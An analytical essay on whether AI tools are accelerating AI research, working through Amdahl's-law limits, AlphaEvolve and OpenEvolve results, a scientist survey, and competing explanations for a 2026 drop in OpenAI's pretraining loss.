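If human time and computing each make up half the cost of an experiment, making human time 10 times cheaper lowers the total cost from 1 to 0.55, so the same budget allows 1.8 times as many experiments. Making human time 100 times cheaper lowers the cost to 0.505 and allows 1.98 times as many. Even if human time were free, the computing cost would remain, so savings in human time alone can at most double the number of experiments. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

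The calculation assumes that a laboratory can use the money it saves on wages to buy more computing. If it has a fixed number of GPUs and they are always busy, those savings do not allow any extra experiments.

Cutting the cost of computing as well moves the limit:

| | Computing costs the same | Computing costs half | Computing is 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time 10 times cheaper | 1.8 | 3.3 | 10 |
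| Human time 100 times cheaper | 2.0 | 3.9 | 18 |
| Human time free | 2 | 4 | 20 |

If computing and human time each make up half the cost of an experiment, making human time ten times cheaper raises computing's share to 91 percent. A 10 percent cut in computing costs then allows 10 percent more experiments, compared with 5 percent more at the start. Fast kernels therefore become more valuable as agents take over human work. But any cost that nobody reduces limits the total gain. If interpreting results made up a tenth of the original cost and stays as slow as before, researchers can never run more than ten times as many experiments.

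A limit like this can also keep the gains from compounding. In the middle row of the first table, each doubling took 12 months. If better tools reduced only the human half of the cost, the three doublings would take 12, 18 and 30 months.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has helped speed up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. A person gives it a program to improve and a second program that scores the results. The Gemini models propose changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve tests each version and uses some of the good ones as starting points for the next round. It keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, so an unusual approach has more chance to develop than in Karpathy's autoresearch, which discards every change that doesn't improve the score.

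Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used their system, AlphaEvolve, to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. They used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule for choosing tile size on half of a collection of real matrix shapes, then tested the rule on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the engineers' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The work took days, while engineers had needed months for this kind of tuning.

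The gap between 23 percent and 1 percent is another result of speeding up only part of the work. A kernel that is 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time to run. If this shortened training by 1 percent, the kernel accounted for only about 5 percent of training time, and even an instant kernel couldn't have saved more than that 5 percent.

Cutting a leading model's training time by 1 percent saves a lot of money, but gains of that size compound slowly. If every round of improvement saved 1 percent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and wrote that a round of feedback takes months. At two rounds a year, halving the time would take about 35 years. Current agents write much better kernels and can work on many at once, so a round could now save more. Novikov and colleagues did not measure whether the time saved on training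 led to a better AlphaEvolve.

### New algorithms for a few dollars

People outside Google can run the same kind of search. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, used mainly OpenEvolve, a free program based on AlphaEvolve, on 11 problems in computer systems research. This field studies how to run networks, databases and large groups of machines efficiently. Several of the problems concerned the systems that run AI models:

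| Problem | Result | Search time | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading a model's work across GPUs | As even as an AI company's own program, and at least twice as fast | 5 hours | Up to $10 |
| Deciding which GPUs should run which models | 18.5% cheaper than the published method | 40 minutes | Up to $5 |
| Reordering a table so that a language model can reuse earlier work | About as much reuse, found 3.9 times as fast | 1 hour | Up to $7 |
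| Attention that skips some pairs of tokens | 7% better on a combined measure of error and pairs computed | 4 hours | Up to $15 |
| Compressing a model's parameters | Similar size, but 14.2% worse predictions | 12 hours | Up to $20 |

The first problem arises in models made of many sub-networks, called experts, where each token uses only a few of them. Some experts are busier than others, so a program has to rearrange them across the GPUs whenever the load changes. A free program from DeepSeek took 540 milliseconds to do this, and an unpublished one from a leading AI company took 19.6. OpenEvolve's version was five times as fast as the company's according to the paper's text, but twice as fast according to its summary table. Even a fivefold speedup saves only 16 milliseconds, whereas the company's engineers had already saved 520 compared with DeepSeek's program.

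Cheng and colleagues expect a "virtuous cycle" in which AI improves the systems that run AI and discovery keeps accelerating. Their experiments cover only the first part of that cycle. Better ways of running language models would make OpenEvolve cheaper, but the searches already cost $20 or less. Halving that price would save little compared with the few hours to few days a researcher needed to set up each problem, and the table doesn't include that time.

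In a survey, 31 PhD students reported spending 21.5 percent of their research time designing algorithms and 20.1 percent evaluating them, the two stages that OpenEvolve automates. If both stages took no time, a student could finish at most 1 / (1 − 0.416), or 1.7 times as many projects, because choosing a problem, building a way to test solutions and writing the paper would take as long as before. Coding agents can now help with some of this remaining work, which raises the limit.

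### The bottleneck moves

When one stage of research speeds up, unfinished work can pile up at the next. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of this time back into research. About 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 percent had a shrinking one.

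Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week allows about 1.2 times as much work. That is a one-off gain unless the saving keeps growing. The backlog suggests that many scientists now get ideas faster than they can test them, as Weitzman's theory would predict. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and checking results, including AI output. They also found a tilt towards safer questions, which would make research less varied even if its volume grew.

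These are scientists' own impressions, collected by a company that sells AI. A longer list of hypotheses may also include many weak ones that an AI model suggested and a scientist would once have dismissed. The finding applies only partly to machine learning, because a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, while most machine learning experiments are programs that an agent can start immediately if a GPU is free.

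Judgement may be a harder bottleneck to remove in machine learning. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve work on problems that a program can score, but no program can reliably score the choice of a research direction. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR tested models on tasks that require more judgement, such as designing a new test of AI abilities. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If models don't improve at such choices, people will still have to make them, and their time will limit the loop again.

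### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most striking recent sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token.

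overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In other words, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted one straight line to pretraining loss up to February 2026 and another to the months since. Loss fell by 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, or 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is surprising because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in computing power than the last.

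The factor of seven is large partly because progress in the earlier period was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The unusually large GPT-4.5 was an exception, with about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's models did improve a great deal in those years, but mainly through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so doesn't affect this measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) reports a similar pattern in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, capability scores rose about half as fast over time as those of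 the best open-weight models. Loss that falls seven times faster therefore doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster, and METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic at only about twofold.

### Explanations besides better tools

OpenAI may simply have fixed a problem that had held back its pretraining. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on METR's analysis, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Fixing the problem would also have let the company use computing power that it had been unable to put into larger training runs.

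A backlog like this can look like acceleration even if research never sped up. Suppose researchers find improvements worth 0.05 of loss every year, but none of them reaches a finished model for two years. When the company then uses them all, loss drops by 0.10 within months. After that, the pace returns to 0.05 a year. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found. It fits the timing well and doesn't require AI to have contributed.

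More computing power could explain some of the drop even without a backlog. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a developer doesn't need enormous training runs to make progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a large drop for an unreleased model from November. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. This evidence doesn't show how much computing power OpenAI used.

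Better training data is another candidate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score on a set of tests by a factor of 12.0, while better designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which can learn from a lot of text without much filtering.

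The data explanation is partly compatible with the tools explanation, though. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past data improvements are of a kind automated researchers could find by trial and error. If agents at OpenAI tested thousands of ways to filter text, better tools and better data would both be correct explanations.

The last possibility is that the measurement is misleading. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. With GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't by itself produce a drop in 2026. Newer models may also have trained on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code more than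 on other text.

Each explanation predicts something that OpenAI could check:

| Explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| A flaw in the measurement | Loss per byte on several new collections of code and prose |
| More computing power | A graph of loss against training operations instead of dates |
| A backlog of human research | The date when researchers first tested each improvement |
| Better data | Training an old design on the new data and a new design on the old data |
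| Better tools | Records of which improvements agents found, and a repeat of the search with older agents |

Raschka has asked for the graph of loss against training operations, which would probably be the most informative test. Suppose the older models on it show that loss falls by 0.04 with each tenfold increase in computing. If a 2026 model has a loss 0.12 lower and used a thousand times as much computing, the extra computing accounts for the whole drop. If it used only ten times as much, the remaining 0.08 must come from data, design or better training methods, and the other tests would show how much of that is due to researchers' tools.

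The gains compound only if the improved models make the next round of improvements come sooner than it otherwise would. Even proof that agents found most of the improvements wouldn't establish this. OpenAI could test for it by giving two teams the same budget and unsolved pretraining problem, with one team using current agents and the other using agents from a year earlier.

Pachocki's forecast offers a rougher test. He thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. If loss falls more slowly that year, the backlog will look like the better explanation. If the fall steepens again without a matching jump in computing power, compounding will become much more plausible.
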